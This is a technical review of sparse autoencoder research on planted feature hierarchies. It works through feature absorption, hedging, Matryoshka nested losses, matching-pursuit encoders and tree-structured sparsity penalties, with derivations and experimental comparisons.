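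Alignment improved as the penalty increased to $\lambda = 0.003$, then fell at 0.01, where the codes also became denser. Plascencia notes that this fits the known tendency of L1 penalties to shrink activations, but the experiment doesn't isolate shrinkage as the cause. Doubling the number of latents at $\lambda = 0.001$ raised the share of matched features from 0.1 to 3.6 percent and produced the only duplicates, which appeared in 5 of 20 runs. Nesting made little difference until 80 percent of the pairs were nested, when alignment declined slightly.

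Plascencia ran two further tests at the setting with the highest median cosine. Doubling training to 400,000 updates raised the median from 0.727 to 0.729. Ordinary minibatch training with batches of 4,096 reached a median of 0.739 and took about ten minutes for all 20 runs, compared with about ten hours for the original procedure.

That speed made it practical to run the full grid of 165 settings. Plascencia trained another 3,300 SAEs with minibatches across the grid and again found no full recoveries or merges. The highest average share of matched features in any setting was 4.6 percent, with 512 latents and no nesting. When every pair was nested, the highest average was 4.5 percent.

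### Why the two experiments disagree

Recovery was just as poor without nesting, which makes the absence of merges less surprising. If training doesn't bring atoms close to individual features, it is unlikely to bring them close to precise mixtures of two features.

Superposition is one plausible cause of the poor recovery. The four-feature model has perpendicular directions, while MAIS-O43 has four features per dimension. But that ratio alone doesn't prevent recovery. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) used the same ratio, planting 3,072 independent features in 768 dimensions, with 60 active on average. A ReLU SAE's atoms matched them with an average cosine of 0.98. At 16 features per dimension, the average fell to 0.37. The directions in MAIS-O43 do overlap more than those in the four-per-dimension test, with a typical nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.37 against roughly 0.14.

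Sparse autoencoders can recover features even under heavy crowding. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average and one latent per feature. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them when all the features fired equally often. BatchTopK found an atom with a cosine above 0.8 for only three features, and JumpReLU also recovered almost none. The method of enforcing sparsity can therefore determine whether recovery succeeds, and Plascencia tested only L1. It is too early to expect TopK to solve MAIS-O43, though, because it did worse than the ReLU SAE at 8, 12 and 16 features per dimension in Choi and colleagues' data.

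The number of features active at once might also matter. An average input has 0.4 active features in the four-feature model and up to 8 in MAIS-O43. Nesting every pair in MAIS-O43 cuts the average to 4.1, but alignment got worse. This is only weak evidence against density as the cause, because nesting also makes half the features very rare. The successful ReLU run of Choi and colleagues had 60 active features in 768 dimensions, or 8 percent, between the 6 and 12 percent of MAIS-O43.

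The penalty may also have been too weak, although increasing it within the tested range eventually made results worse. The superposed variant of Chanin's toy model used $\lambda = 0.03$. MAIS-O43 halves the squared error in its loss, so the equivalent penalty is 0.015, just above the largest value tested. Plascencia's doubled training run used $\lambda = 0.003$, so training at 0.01 may still have been too slow.

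The encoder, which computes each latent's activation from a single weighted sum, may also be part of the problem. Choi and colleagues kept trained dictionaries fixed and searched for better coefficients on each input. At four features per dimension, the correlation between the ReLU SAE's coefficients and the true ones rose from 0.83 to 0.98. When the dictionary was poor, the search hardly helped. They then removed the encoder from training and searched for coefficients before every dictionary update. This method recovered the planted features almost perfectly in all 16 of their settings. It also refits the coefficients and penalises similar atoms that fire together, so the search may not be the only reason it succeeded.

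Nobody has reported this comparison on the MAIS-O43 data. It would be especially informative there, because the two-feature theorem assumes ideal coefficients and predicts merging. Removing the encoder might replace the diffuse solution with absorption.

Plascencia's activity threshold could explain only part of the result. Plascencia counts any activation above $10^{-8}$ as firing, so the codes may look dense because many latents have negligible activations. A count with a higher threshold would settle this, but Plascencia doesn't report one. The threshold cannot explain the low cosines, which don't depend on it. The low threshold also cannot cause merged atoms to be missed, because it makes more atoms eligible to count as merged.

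That leaves the rarity of the children. A nested child fires on one input in 1,024. At $\lambda = 0.01$ and unit strength, merging it with its parent saves

$$\lambda p\,(2 - \sqrt{2}) = 0.01 \times \frac{1}{1024} \times 0.586 \approx 6 \times 10^{-6}$$

per sample for each pair. This sounds too small to matter, but the saving in the four-feature model was even smaller, at about $9 \times 10^{-7}$, and that SAE still absorbed the parent. The saving's share of the total penalty is more informative. At unit strength, the true code's penalty is $0.4\lambda$ in the four-feature model and $4.1\lambda$ in MAIS-O43 with every pair nested. Merging one pair removes about 7 percent of the first and 0.014 percent of the second. It is plausible that interference from the other features swamps so small an incentive.

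Rare features are hard to learn even without a hierarchy. When Korznikov and colleagues gave their independent features widely varying firing rates, TopK recovered 43 percent of them and the other designs recovered 7 to 9 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. Without a control that matches firing rates, we can't tell whether nesting adds any difficulty in MAIS-O43.

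Of these explanations, Plascencia's experiments directly test only short training, the optimiser, the penalty (within the range tried) and the number of latents. None of these experiments produced full recovery or a merge. Results on other planted datasets support superposition, the encoder and the type of SAE as explanations, but these remain untested on this dataset.

### Telling absorption, a diffuse solution and undertraining apart

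Checking the features outside the tree first helps distinguish absorption from a diffuse solution. In the four-feature model, the two unrelated features kept perfect atoms while the atoms for the nested pair changed. In a diffuse solution, most atoms match poorly whether or not their features belong to a tree. If the unrelated features also have low cosines with their atoms, a parent latent's low firing rate is not good evidence of absorption.

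The L0 also helps distinguish absorption from a diffuse solution, provided the experimenter measures it at more than one activity threshold. Absorption tends to lower the L0 slightly, while a diffuse solution raises it many times over. TopK and BatchTopK fix the L0 in advance, so a similar failure would appear as poor reconstruction instead. Korznikov and colleagues' BatchTopK SAE had the correct L0 of 20 but explained only about 67 percent of the variance.

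To check for undertraining, the experimenter should continue the run and track the cosines with the planted features, as Plascencia did. A flat loss curve doesn't rule out undertraining. Korznikov and colleagues trained a JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B whose explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 percent of training, close to its final 0.86, even though most of its atoms had barely moved from their random starting directions. In MAIS-O43, too, the reconstruction error dropped sharply within a few thousand updates, while the L1 term kept falling slowly.

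Without planted features, agreement between training runs is a partial check for a diffuse solution. In synthetic tests by Choi and colleagues, this agreement correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true dictionary. It probably cannot detect absorption, because several runs could learn the same absorbing dictionary.

Chanin and colleagues suggest looking for absorption in latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ, but they caution that the difference can have other causes. Superposition could also produce it, since an encoder row may need to cancel interference from overlapping features.

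A more specific check is whether another latent fires in place of the parent. In their geometric study of SAE concepts, Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happened for first-letter latents. Across SAEs, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the standard absorption rate, compared with 0.15 for the parent's miss rate. A parent latent missed 84 Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-" that a linear probe classified correctly, but only one of these misses was absorption. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rest to the language model's weak encoding of those words' first letters.

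## Training nested Matryoshka autoencoders on planted trees

In a flat SAE, a parent latent can stay inactive when a child feature fires, because the child latent is always available to supply the parent's direction. A Matryoshka SAE also trains its first latents to reconstruct each input without the later ones. On small planted trees, this prevents nearly all of this absorption but introduces a milder fault, in which the parent latent learns part of its children's directions.

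### The nested loss

Bussmann and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal{M}$ of increasing sizes, the last of which is the full dictionary. Each size $m$ defines a prefix, the first $m$ latents, and the training loss adds up the losses of all the prefixes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \big( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}_m \big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\hat{a}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents and $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on them. The prefixes share one encoder and one decoder, so a latent has the same activation in every prefix that contains it. A BatchTopK SAE has no penalty term. It selects its active latents once, from the whole dictionary, and each prefix uses the selected latents it contains.

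To see the effect on absorption, take a parent $a$ and child $b$ that are perpendicular and fire at strength 1. The SAE has two latents and prefixes of size 1 and 2. On the input $a + b$, the true dictionary $\{a, b\}$ and the absorbing dictionary $\{a, (a+b)/\sqrt{2}\}$ have these costs:

| Cost on $a + b$ | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, first latent only | 1 | 2 |
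| L1 norm, first latent only | 1 | 0 |
| Squared error, both latents | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm, both latents | 2 | 1.414 |
| Total loss | $1 + 3\lambda$ | $2 + 1.414\lambda$ |

When the parent latent is inactive, the first prefix reconstructs nothing and its error doubles. Absorption therefore lowers the total loss only if $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.63, whereas in a flat SAE any positive $\lambda$ is enough.

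The protection depends on having a prefix that contains the parent latent but not the child. If both are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither. The extra error then never occurs, and absorption lowers the loss by $0.586\lambda$ in each prefix that contains the pair, as in a flat SAE.

### Fixed and sampled prefixes

With fixed prefixes, the experimenter sets the boundaries before training. Only a parent and child on opposite sides of a boundary are then protected, and they are protected on every batch. The experimenter can instead draw new prefix lengths for each batch, so that a boundary can fall anywhere. Nabeshima used ten lengths per batch. One was always the full dictionary, because the last latents would otherwise get little training. The other nine came from a truncated Pareto distribution, which favours short prefixes.

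Sampling protects neighbouring latents only weakly. Suppose the lengths are drawn from a Pareto distribution with shape 0.5, as in Bussmann's toy experiment, and rounded down. In a dictionary of 20 latents, a draw separates the first latent from the second nearly 40 percent of the time, and the tenth from the eleventh about 2 percent of the time. In a dictionary of 25,000 latents, a draw separates latent 10,000 from the next one about once in two million. With nine draws per batch, absorption between those two latents would add an average error of about 0.0000045 per joint input, and would lower the average loss for any $\lambda$ above roughly 0.00001.

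Nabeshima suspected that this would matter most when the child fires about as often as the parent fires alone, and left it as an open problem. In tests on a language model, Bussmann and colleagues found that sampled prefixes performed similarly to fixed ones or slightly worse, and they used fixed ones in their main experiments.

### The toy tree

Nabeshima and Bussmann's group trained a flat SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on the small tree described earlier, with one latent for each planted feature. In the 2025 version, both SAEs had 20 latents, 20 dimensions and a ReLU encoder. Bussmann and colleagues trained each for 40,000 steps of 200 samples, or 8 million in all, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.03. The Matryoshka SAE used ten sampled prefixes and an L1 penalty on normalised activations. A controller adjusted the penalty to bring the L0 to 1.2338, the true average number of active features.

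In the flat SAE, parent latents did not fire when their children fired. The heat map of atoms against planted features showed high similarity between parents and children. In the Matryoshka SAE, each parent latent stayed active no matter which child was present, and the heat map had a clear diagonal with small nonzero values elsewhere.

The evidence is a set of heat maps and the firing patterns from one batch, but the contrast is visible without statistics. Bussmann and colleagues list the sparsity controller among the parts specific to the Matryoshka SAE, so the two SAEs may have differed in more than the nested loss. This possible confound probably does not explain the result, since by the loss comparison a flat SAE should show absorption at any positive penalty. The controller also requires the true L0, which nobody knows for a language model.

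Nabeshima's earlier version used 20,000 steps and a logarithmic sparsity penalty for both SAEs. It also reordered the latents at every batch, moving those that contributed most to the reconstruction to the front. Nabeshima later withdrew the claim that reordering helped, after finding that training without it solved the toy tree about as often. Neither variant solved it every time; on some runs a few latents, most often just one, got stuck in a bad state.

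### Where the remaining mixing comes from

The small off-diagonal values in the heat map show that each parent atom has a slight positive component along its children, while each child atom has a slight negative component along its siblings and a very small one along its parent. Parent latents also fire a little more strongly when a child is present, which Nabeshima noticed but couldn't explain.

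David Chanin, who had led the work on absorption, asked in a comment whether sampling caused the mixing, since a child latent is sometimes present and sometimes absent. Nabeshima tested this by including every possible prefix in every batch, and the same mixing appeared in the better of two runs. The other run failed to represent one of the features. Nabeshima then proposed that the mixing came from prefixes that contain the parent latent but not the child latent. Their error is large whenever the child fires, and adding a little of each child to the parent atom reduces it. When a longer prefix includes a child latent, that latent must then cancel the parts of its siblings that the parent latent has added.

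Chanin reduced the problem to one parent and two children, with fixed prefixes of one and three latents and no reordering, and the mixing remained. Chanin then trained an ordinary SAE with only one latent on the same data, and its atom was the same kind of mixture. This contradicted the assumption behind the Matryoshka design that a narrow SAE learns clean parents. *Broken Latents* likewise concluded that Matryoshka SAEs should not be expected to solve absorption perfectly.

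The blend can be calculated exactly for a simple case. Suppose an SAE has one latent and no bias, and a child is present in 30 percent of the parent's firings. Both features fire at strength 1 in perpendicular directions. If the latent's atom is a unit vector $w$, the best reconstruction of an input $x$ is its projection onto $w$, and the error is $\|x\|^2 - (w^\top x)^2$. Minimising the average error therefore means maximising $w^\top M w$, where $M$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the parent's firings:

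$$M = 0.7\, aa^\top + 0.3\,(a+b)(a+b)^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The solution is the eigenvector of $M$ with the largest eigenvalue, 1.111. It has a cosine of 0.94 with the parent and 0.35 with the child. Its average squared error is $1.3 - 1.111 = 0.189$, compared with 0.3 for a latent that points exactly along the parent. Relative to that latent, the error rises from 0 to 0.12 when the parent fires alone, but falls from 1 to 0.35 when the child is also present.

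The blend grows with the child's share of the parent's firings:

| Child's share | Cosine with parent | Cosine with child | Error, pure parent | Error, best direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.999 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.047 |
| 20% | 0.97 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.153 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.189 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.191 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.115 |

This calculation also accounts for two of the oddities in the toy results. If the child is present on 30 percent of the parent's inputs, a latent along the best direction fires at 0.94 on the parent alone and at 1.28 when both are present. In the second case it contributes 1.21 times the parent direction, which is too much. A second latent that completes the reconstruction has to subtract the excess, so its atom has a negative component along the parent. Nabeshima had listed that component as something the prefix hypothesis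 did not explain.

Adding more prefixes would not fix this. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) extends the nested loss to a strict ordering of latents, starting from an older theorem about linear autoencoders. If the atoms are perpendicular unit vectors and every prefix length has some chance of being drawn, the nested loss has a unique solution, the eigenvectors in order of their eigenvalues. In the example, these are the blend and the direction perpendicular to it. A strict ordering can therefore make different training runs learn the same directions, but in the linear case those directions match neither planted feature.

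The exchange led to the question of whether an SAE should recover the planted features or clusters of inputs. Scoring against a planted tree counts the blend as an error, though a much smaller one than absorption.

### Hedging in theory and experiment

Five months later the one-latent result had grown into a theory of hedging. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and varied only how the features fired together. The first feature fired on 25 percent of inputs. The table gives the second feature's rate in each experiment:

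| Relation to the first feature | Rate when the first fires | Rate when it does not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | The first feature only |
| Child | 0.2 | 0 | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | A blend at an L1 penalty of 0.001; the first feature only at 0.1 |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | The first feature minus part of the second |

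If a child feature is active in 20 percent of the samples where its parent is active, the eigenvector contains 0.236 times as much of the child as of the parent, close to the observed ratio of one quarter. In the independent case, the decoder's constant offset included the second feature at a strength of 0.2, which is that feature's average value.

A stronger L1 penalty removed the blend only for positively correlated features. The second of these features sometimes fires alone, and a blended latent also fires on those inputs, so the penalty applies more often. A child never fires without its parent, so adding part of the child to the parent latent does not make the latent fire more often. For a parent and child, the loss of a one-latent tied SAE was lowest between the parent and the joint direction, both without an L1 penalty and with one of 0.1.

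With a second latent, the SAE recovered both correlated features perfectly, whether the correlation was positive or negative. Hedging therefore comes from having too few latents. When the features are a parent and child, however, adding the second latent replaces hedging with absorption. In the parent latent's weights, hedging adds the child feature to the encoder and decoder about equally, whereas absorption subtracts it from the encoder alone.

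The inner prefixes of a Matryoshka SAE always have too few latents, however wide the full dictionary is. Chanin and colleagues conclude that this type of SAE reduces absorption but increases hedging.

To look for hedging in language models, the experimenters added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unmodified copy. If an old latent had included part of a feature that now got its own latent, the old latent's decoder direction should move along the new one's. They measured this movement and subtracted the movement along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was far stronger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and it was still above zero at 65,536. In one case, the new latent represented stylesheet links in web pages, and the existing latent that changed most along its direction represented the "rel" attribute, which such links use. This measure can't distinguish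 a hierarchy from an ordinary correlation, so the results support the prediction about width more than any claim about trees.

### Reweighting the nested losses

Hedging and absorption push the parent latent's encoder in opposite directions. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave each prefix its own weight:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \big( \|a - \hat{a}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{S}_m \big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

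Equal weights of 1 give an ordinary Matryoshka SAE. Setting every weight except the last to zero gives a flat one.

The two-latent example shows what the weight does. Let the full dictionary have weight 1 and the one-latent prefix have weight $\beta$. Ignoring sparsity for the moment, suppose the parent atom is tilted by an angle $\theta$ towards a child with share $p$. On joint inputs, the child latent can correct the full reconstruction whatever the tilt. When the parent fires alone it cannot, because that would require a negative activation, so the tilt causes an error in both losses. Minimising their weighted sum gives

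$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2p\beta}{(1-p)(1+\beta)}$$

For $p = 0.3$ the results are:

| Inner weight $\beta$ | Parent atom's cosine with parent | Parent atom's cosine with child | Parent latent's activation with the child, relative to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.996 | 0.08 | 1.09 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.21 |
| Inner loss only | 0.94 | 0.35 | 1.37 |

The full reconstruction loss thus removes much of the hedging by itself, so the mixing should be milder in a Matryoshka SAE than in a one-latent SAE. At equal weights, each atom has a cosine of 0.98 with its feature, so the MCC is 0.98, compared with 0.854 for total absorption of the same child. But the reconstruction error is about 2 percent of the inputs' squared length, while the absorbing dictionary has no error.

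A small L1 penalty, by contrast, pushes the autoencoder toward absorption. It lowers the parent latent's activation on joint inputs by about $\lambda(1+\beta)/2\beta$. This reduction grows as the inner weight $\beta$ shrinks, and absorption returns when $\beta$ is low enough.

Chanin and colleagues tested the balance between the inner and outer losses on a parent that fires on 25 percent of inputs and three children that each fire on 15 percent of those inputs. The SAE had four latents and one inner prefix containing only the first latent. With no inner loss, the parent latent's encoder had negative components along the children. When they stopped the outer loss from changing the first latent, which amounts to an infinite $\beta$, the components were positive. At $\beta = 0.25$ the two effects nearly cancelled and the SAE was almost perfect.

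Each run started at the correct dictionary to keep the latents in the same order and make the results easy to compare. The experiment therefore shows which way the loss pulls an SAE away from that dictionary, but not that training from a random start would find it.

A single weight can't balance children of different frequencies. For children with shares of 2, 20 and 50 percent, the best compromise was $\beta = 0.17$, but the parent latent still hedged slightly towards the most frequent child and showed slight absorption by the rarest. This pattern follows from the calculation above, because the tilt grows with the child's share and the loss of activation from the sparsity penalty does not. Chanin and colleagues suggest learning separate weights for individual latents but leave that to future work.

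On Gemma-2-2B, they used five prefixes and multiplied the weight by a constant factor for each smaller prefix. A factor of about 0.75 beat both equal weights and a flat SAE on several measures of latent quality. However, one measure, which tests how cleanly an SAE separates two entangled concepts, improved at higher factors, and they could not explain why.

This result seems to conflict with Bussmann and colleagues' report that giving the inner losses less weight increased absorption. They weighted each loss by the number of latents it added. With their usual five groups, which roughly double in size, this would give the innermost loss about a seventeenth of the outermost loss's weight, while a factor of 0.75 per level gives it about a third. The two results are compatible if a mild reduction helps but a steep one makes the model too much like a flat SAE.

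Another approach is to change the reconstruction loss. *Feature Hedging: Another Way Correlated Features Break SAEs*, an early post, introduced a "snap loss" that removed hedging in toy models. The later paper proposes reweighting.

### Choosing prefixes and spotting failures

The obvious way to choose prefix sizes is to end one prefix at each level of the tree. This was easy in the toy experiments, because the experimenters knew there was one parent and gave the first prefix one latent. For the 128 trees of SynthSAEBench-16k, matching the top three levels would require prefixes of 128, 640 and 2,688 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096, so only their first prefix matches a level.

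This matters less than it seems in that benchmark, because a child's frequency rank is always more than four times its parent's, while each prefix is at most four times as long as the previous one. If the latents take on features in order of frequency, no parent shares a group with its child. In the benchmark's deeper variant, each node has two children, so the same prefixes would put 64 parents in the second group with their children. A reasonable rule for planted data is therefore to lengthen each prefix by a factor no larger than the tree's branching factor, but the branching factor for a language model is unknown.

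More prefixes also lengthen training. In Bussmann and colleagues' experiments, using five prefixes increased training time by about half. Fewer prefixes leave larger groups within which absorption can return, and in their tests a version with three groups showed more absorption than the standard version with five.

The order depends on a feature's strength as well as its frequency. In the earlier example of a child half as frequent as its parent but five times as strong, the best single direction has a cosine of 0.98 with the child and 0.20 with the parent, which is almost exactly the direction of their joint input. The first latent would then be the merged atom, and the nested loss would reward the absorption it is meant to prevent. Planting a few strong children would test this.

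Dead latents, which have stopped firing, are a further problem. The usual auxiliary loss trains them to reconstruct whatever the full SAE has missed. For a latent in the first prefix this is a poor signal, because that prefix has missed far more than the full SAE has. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead compute a separate auxiliary loss for each prefix. For prefix $m$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m \big\| \hat{e}_m - (a - \hat{a}_m) \big\|_2^2$$

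where $\hat{e}_m$ is a reconstruction by the dead latents in the group that ends at $m$. The factor $s_m$ reduces the loss when few of them are dead. Training treats the residual $a - \hat{a}_m$ as fixed, so this term does not alter the live latents' reconstruction.

This version left fewer dead latents and gave better SAEs, especially at a low L0, but Matryoshka SAEs still had many more dead latents at an L0 of 15, the benchmark's lowest setting, than at higher settings. Most of these latents still fired occasionally, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso read as a sign of poor local minima. In a planted-tree test, the experimenter should count dead latents separately for each prefix. With a few hundred dead latents in the last group, the SAE may miss only rare children, but with the same number spread over the first two groups, it could miss most of the roots and their immediate children.

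The conditional firing rate detects absorption but not hedging, because a hedged parent latent fires on every input with the child. The ratio of the parent latent's average activation with the child to its average without the child detects both. If the planted parent has the same average strength in both cases, a ratio below 1 indicates absorption and a ratio above 1 indicates hedging. A ratio of 1 could mean that the two have cancelled in the encoder, so the experimenter should also check the parent atom for components along its children. If the generator scales children by their parent's strength, the comparison needs inputs matched on that strength, because strong children would otherwise tend to occur with strong parents.

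Even a well-balanced Matryoshka SAE recovers only the features. It orders latents from general to specific but doesn't link any child to a particular parent. *Tree SAE* gives this as a reason to build parent-child links into the architecture.

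## Training sequential and tree-constrained dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE changes the loss but keeps the ordinary encoder, which computes every latent from the whole input at once. Matching pursuit replaces that encoder with a series of steps, each working on what the earlier steps left unexplained. Tree penalties and gated architectures either set the parent-child relations between latents in advance or learn them. The sequential encoder has the best published result on a small planted tree, though other parts of the set-up may explain it. Researchers have barely tested the tree-constrained methods on planted data.

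### Matching pursuit as an encoder

Matching pursuit is an old signal-processing algorithm that builds a sparse code greedily. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses it as the encoder of an SAE, called MP-SAE. The residual $r$ starts as the input $x$ minus the decoder's constant offset. With atoms $w_i$ of length 1, each step finds the atom with the largest projection on the residual, adds that projection to the atom's coefficient, and subtracts the atom's contribution:

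$$j = \arg\max_i\, w_i^\top r, \qquad z_j \leftarrow z_j + w_j^\top r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (w_j^\top r)\, w_j$$

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the atom just used, and the error never grows. The residual may not be perpendicular to atoms from earlier steps. Orthogonal matching pursuit, a stricter variant, makes it perpendicular to every atom used so far by refitting all the coefficients at each step.

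Costa and colleagues chose this encoder because parents and children in their planted tree have perpendicular directions, so removing the parent's direction leaves the child's contribution in the residual at full strength. Each step is a simple projection, but the encoder is nonlinear because the second choice depends on the first. They present MP-SAE as a way to study this kind of structure and do not claim that it is a better SAE in general.

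### The 20-feature test

The experiment used a tree of 20 features in 20 dimensions, with four levels of similarity between siblings. Each method trained for 15,000 steps on batches of 200 inputs. The baselines were a ReLU SAE, BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE, all held to the true L0 of 1.36. MP-SAE had no sparsity target and kept taking encoding steps until the residual was shorter than 0.05 or the set of active atoms stopped changing.

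| Cosine between siblings | ReLU and BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absorption | Avoids absorption in some runs, but makes siblings negatively similar | Recovers every atom and coefficient |
| 0.3 | Absorption; some sibling similarity | Inconsistent; misses sibling similarity | Recovers the coefficients exactly |
| 0.6 | Absorption; some sibling similarity | Misses sibling similarity | Keeps levels apart; recovers part of the similarity |
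| 0.9 | Absorption; children still look similar | Degraded | Keeps levels apart; loses the similarity |

Two of the four Matryoshka runs shown for perpendicular siblings failed outright. Matryoshka does better on error across levels than within them, and the flat SAEs do the opposite. MP-SAE does well on both until the siblings become too similar. The flat SAEs' within-level score is weak evidence in their favor, because absorption alone makes sibling atoms similar.

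MP-SAE's errors with similar siblings must come from learning the atoms, because the true atoms would give the right code at any similarity below 1. Siblings are mutually exclusive in this tree, so suppose a parent fires at strength $p$ and only one of its children fires, at strength $c$. The parent's atom has projection $p$, the child's has $c$, and a sibling's with similarity 0.9 to the child's has only $0.9c$. The encoder therefore picks the parent's and child's atoms, in either order, and leaves no residual.

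A plausible reason for the difficulty is that one atom can easily approximate several similar siblings. With three siblings, the average direction accounts for 53 percent of each sibling's squared length when their pairwise cosine is 0.3, 73 percent at 0.6 and 93 percent at 0.9. An atom along that average removes most of the error, so training gains less from telling the siblings apart.

### Why pursuit alone does not undo absorption

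Take a perpendicular parent $a$ and child $b$, both firing at 1.5, and give the encoder the absorbing dictionary $\{a, u\}$ with $u = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$. The projections are

$$a^\top x = 1.5, \qquad u^\top x = \frac{1.5 + 1.5}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 2.12$$

Pursuit picks the joint atom $u$, which reconstructs the input exactly, and stops, so the parent atom never fires. The true dictionary $\{a, b\}$ also reaches zero error but needs two steps. Selecting atoms one at a time therefore does not protect against losing the parent atom when strengths are constant.

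The generator of Costa and colleagues draws the two strengths independently, and this does favour the true atoms. For example, if the parent fires at 1.8 and the child at 1.2:

| Step | True dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks $a$ at 1.8, leaving $1.2b$ | Picks $u$ at 2.12, leaving $0.3(a - b)$ |
| 2 | Picks $b$ at 1.2, leaving nothing | Picks $a$ at 0.3, leaving $-0.3b$ |

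No atom in the absorbing dictionary has a positive projection on $-0.3b$, so the encoder stops there, with a squared error of 0.09. Averaged over the generator's strengths, the error on inputs with both features is about 0.047, compared with zero for the true dictionary. (If the encoder also accepted negative projections, it could reduce the error further by alternating between the two atoms.) Making the child's strength scale with the parent's, as SynthSAEBench-16k does, would shrink the true dictionary's advantage.

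Reconstruction error still can't be the whole explanation, because atoms other than the planted ones can achieve the same error. If $a$ and $b$ tilt together by 10 degrees, so that they stay perpendicular and the parent's atom leans away from the child, a lone parent has a positive projection on both atoms, and two steps reconstruct it perfectly. The loss has no sparsity term to penalise the extra step. Yet the trained MP-SAE found the planted atoms and the planted number of active features, so something about the course of training must have led it there. Parents fire without a child 40 percent of the time in this tree, which may help by drawing an atom toward each parent early in training.

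Unlike the baselines, MP-SAE also used tied weights, which were enough to remove absorption from a flat SAE in the four-feature model. The comparison on the 20-feature tree therefore needed a flat SAE with tied weights as a baseline. Without it, we can't tell how much of MP-SAE's success came from taking several steps rather than from tying the weights.

The test also lacks superposition. Its 20 directions are perpendicular, so unrelated features cannot distort the first selection. MP-SAE recovers features poorly on SynthSAEBench-16k, where directions overlap.

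### Penalties that follow a tree

Another option is to change the sparsity penalty so that it charges extra for a child without its parent. Jenatton and colleagues do this for their fixed tree. For each node, they form a group $g$ containing the node and all its descendants, and penalise the length of the coefficients in every group:

$$\Omega(z) = \sum_{g} \omega_g \|z_g\|$$

The weights $\omega_g$ are positive, and the length can be the Euclidean norm or the largest absolute value in the group. A leaf appears in its own group and in the group of each ancestor, so using it adds more to the penalty than using a root.

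Their algorithm alternates between updating the coefficients and updating the atoms. Each coefficient update takes a gradient step on the reconstruction error and then a shrinkage step, called a proximal step. With Euclidean lengths, shrinkage multiplies each group by

$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda \omega_g}{\|z_g\|}\right)$$

working from the leaves to the root. If a group is too short, the whole subtree becomes zero. Jenatton and colleagues proved that one pass in this order solves the shrinkage problem exactly, even though the groups overlap.

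Suppose the coefficients before shrinkage are 0.2 for the parent and 1.0 for the child, with a threshold of 0.4. An L1 penalty would set the parent to zero and shrink the child to 0.6. The tree penalty also shrinks the child to 0.6 at first, but then shrinks parent and child together, to 0.07 and 0.22, so the weak parent stays nonzero because its child is strong. If the parent is instead 1.0 and the child 0.3, the tree penalty sets the child to zero and shrinks the parent to 0.6.

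For the two-feature example, the penalty with equal weights is $\sqrt{z_p^2 + z_c^2} + |z_c|$, where $z_p$ and $z_c$ are the coefficients in the parent and child slots. When each feature fires at strength 1 and the code must reconstruct the input exactly, the costs are:

| Atom in parent slot | Atom in child slot | Parent alone | Parent and child |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $b$ | 1 | $1 + \sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$ |
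| $a$ | $u$ | 1 | $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ |
| $u$ | $a$ | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ |

In the first two rows, the penalty is higher for the merged atom than for separate atoms, whereas an L1 penalty is lower for the merged atom. Merging does not change the penalty on the group that contains both coefficients, but it increases the penalty on the child's own group because the merged atom needs a larger coefficient there.

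The third row shows that putting the joint atom in the parent slot can get around the penalty. If the child is present in a fraction $q$ of the parent's firings, the average penalty is $1 + 1.41q$ for the true dictionary and $2 - 0.59q$ for the swapped one. The true dictionary's penalty is therefore lower only if $q < 1/2$, whatever the weights. In the BatchTopK toy experiment, the child fires on 60 percent of its parent's firings, so the penalty would favor the swapped dictionary.

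The penalty also leaves room for partial absorption. Tilt the child's atom toward the parent, along $b + \delta a$, and the cost of the joint input becomes

$$\sqrt{2 - 2\delta + 2\delta^2} + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This is lowest at $\delta \approx 0.31$, where it is 2.30 and the parent's coefficient has dropped to 0.69. The Euclidean tree penalty thus rules out complete absorption for rarer children but favours mild absorption, which reduces the penalty by 0.11 per joint input, a fifth of the reduction from full absorption under L1. Using the largest absolute value instead of the Euclidean length removes this incentive when the strengths are equal, since the penalty is then $2\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ for any tilt toward the parent. Some of the incentive returns if the parent sometimes fires more strongly than the child.

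Jenatton and colleagues denoised images using a fixed tree of wavelets and compared learned tree-structured dictionaries with flat ones on real data, but none of their experiments used a planted dictionary. On image patches with 90 percent of the pixels missing, a tree-structured dictionary had a mean squared error of 0.659, compared with 0.721 for a flat one. The two did about equally well on a newsgroup classification task.

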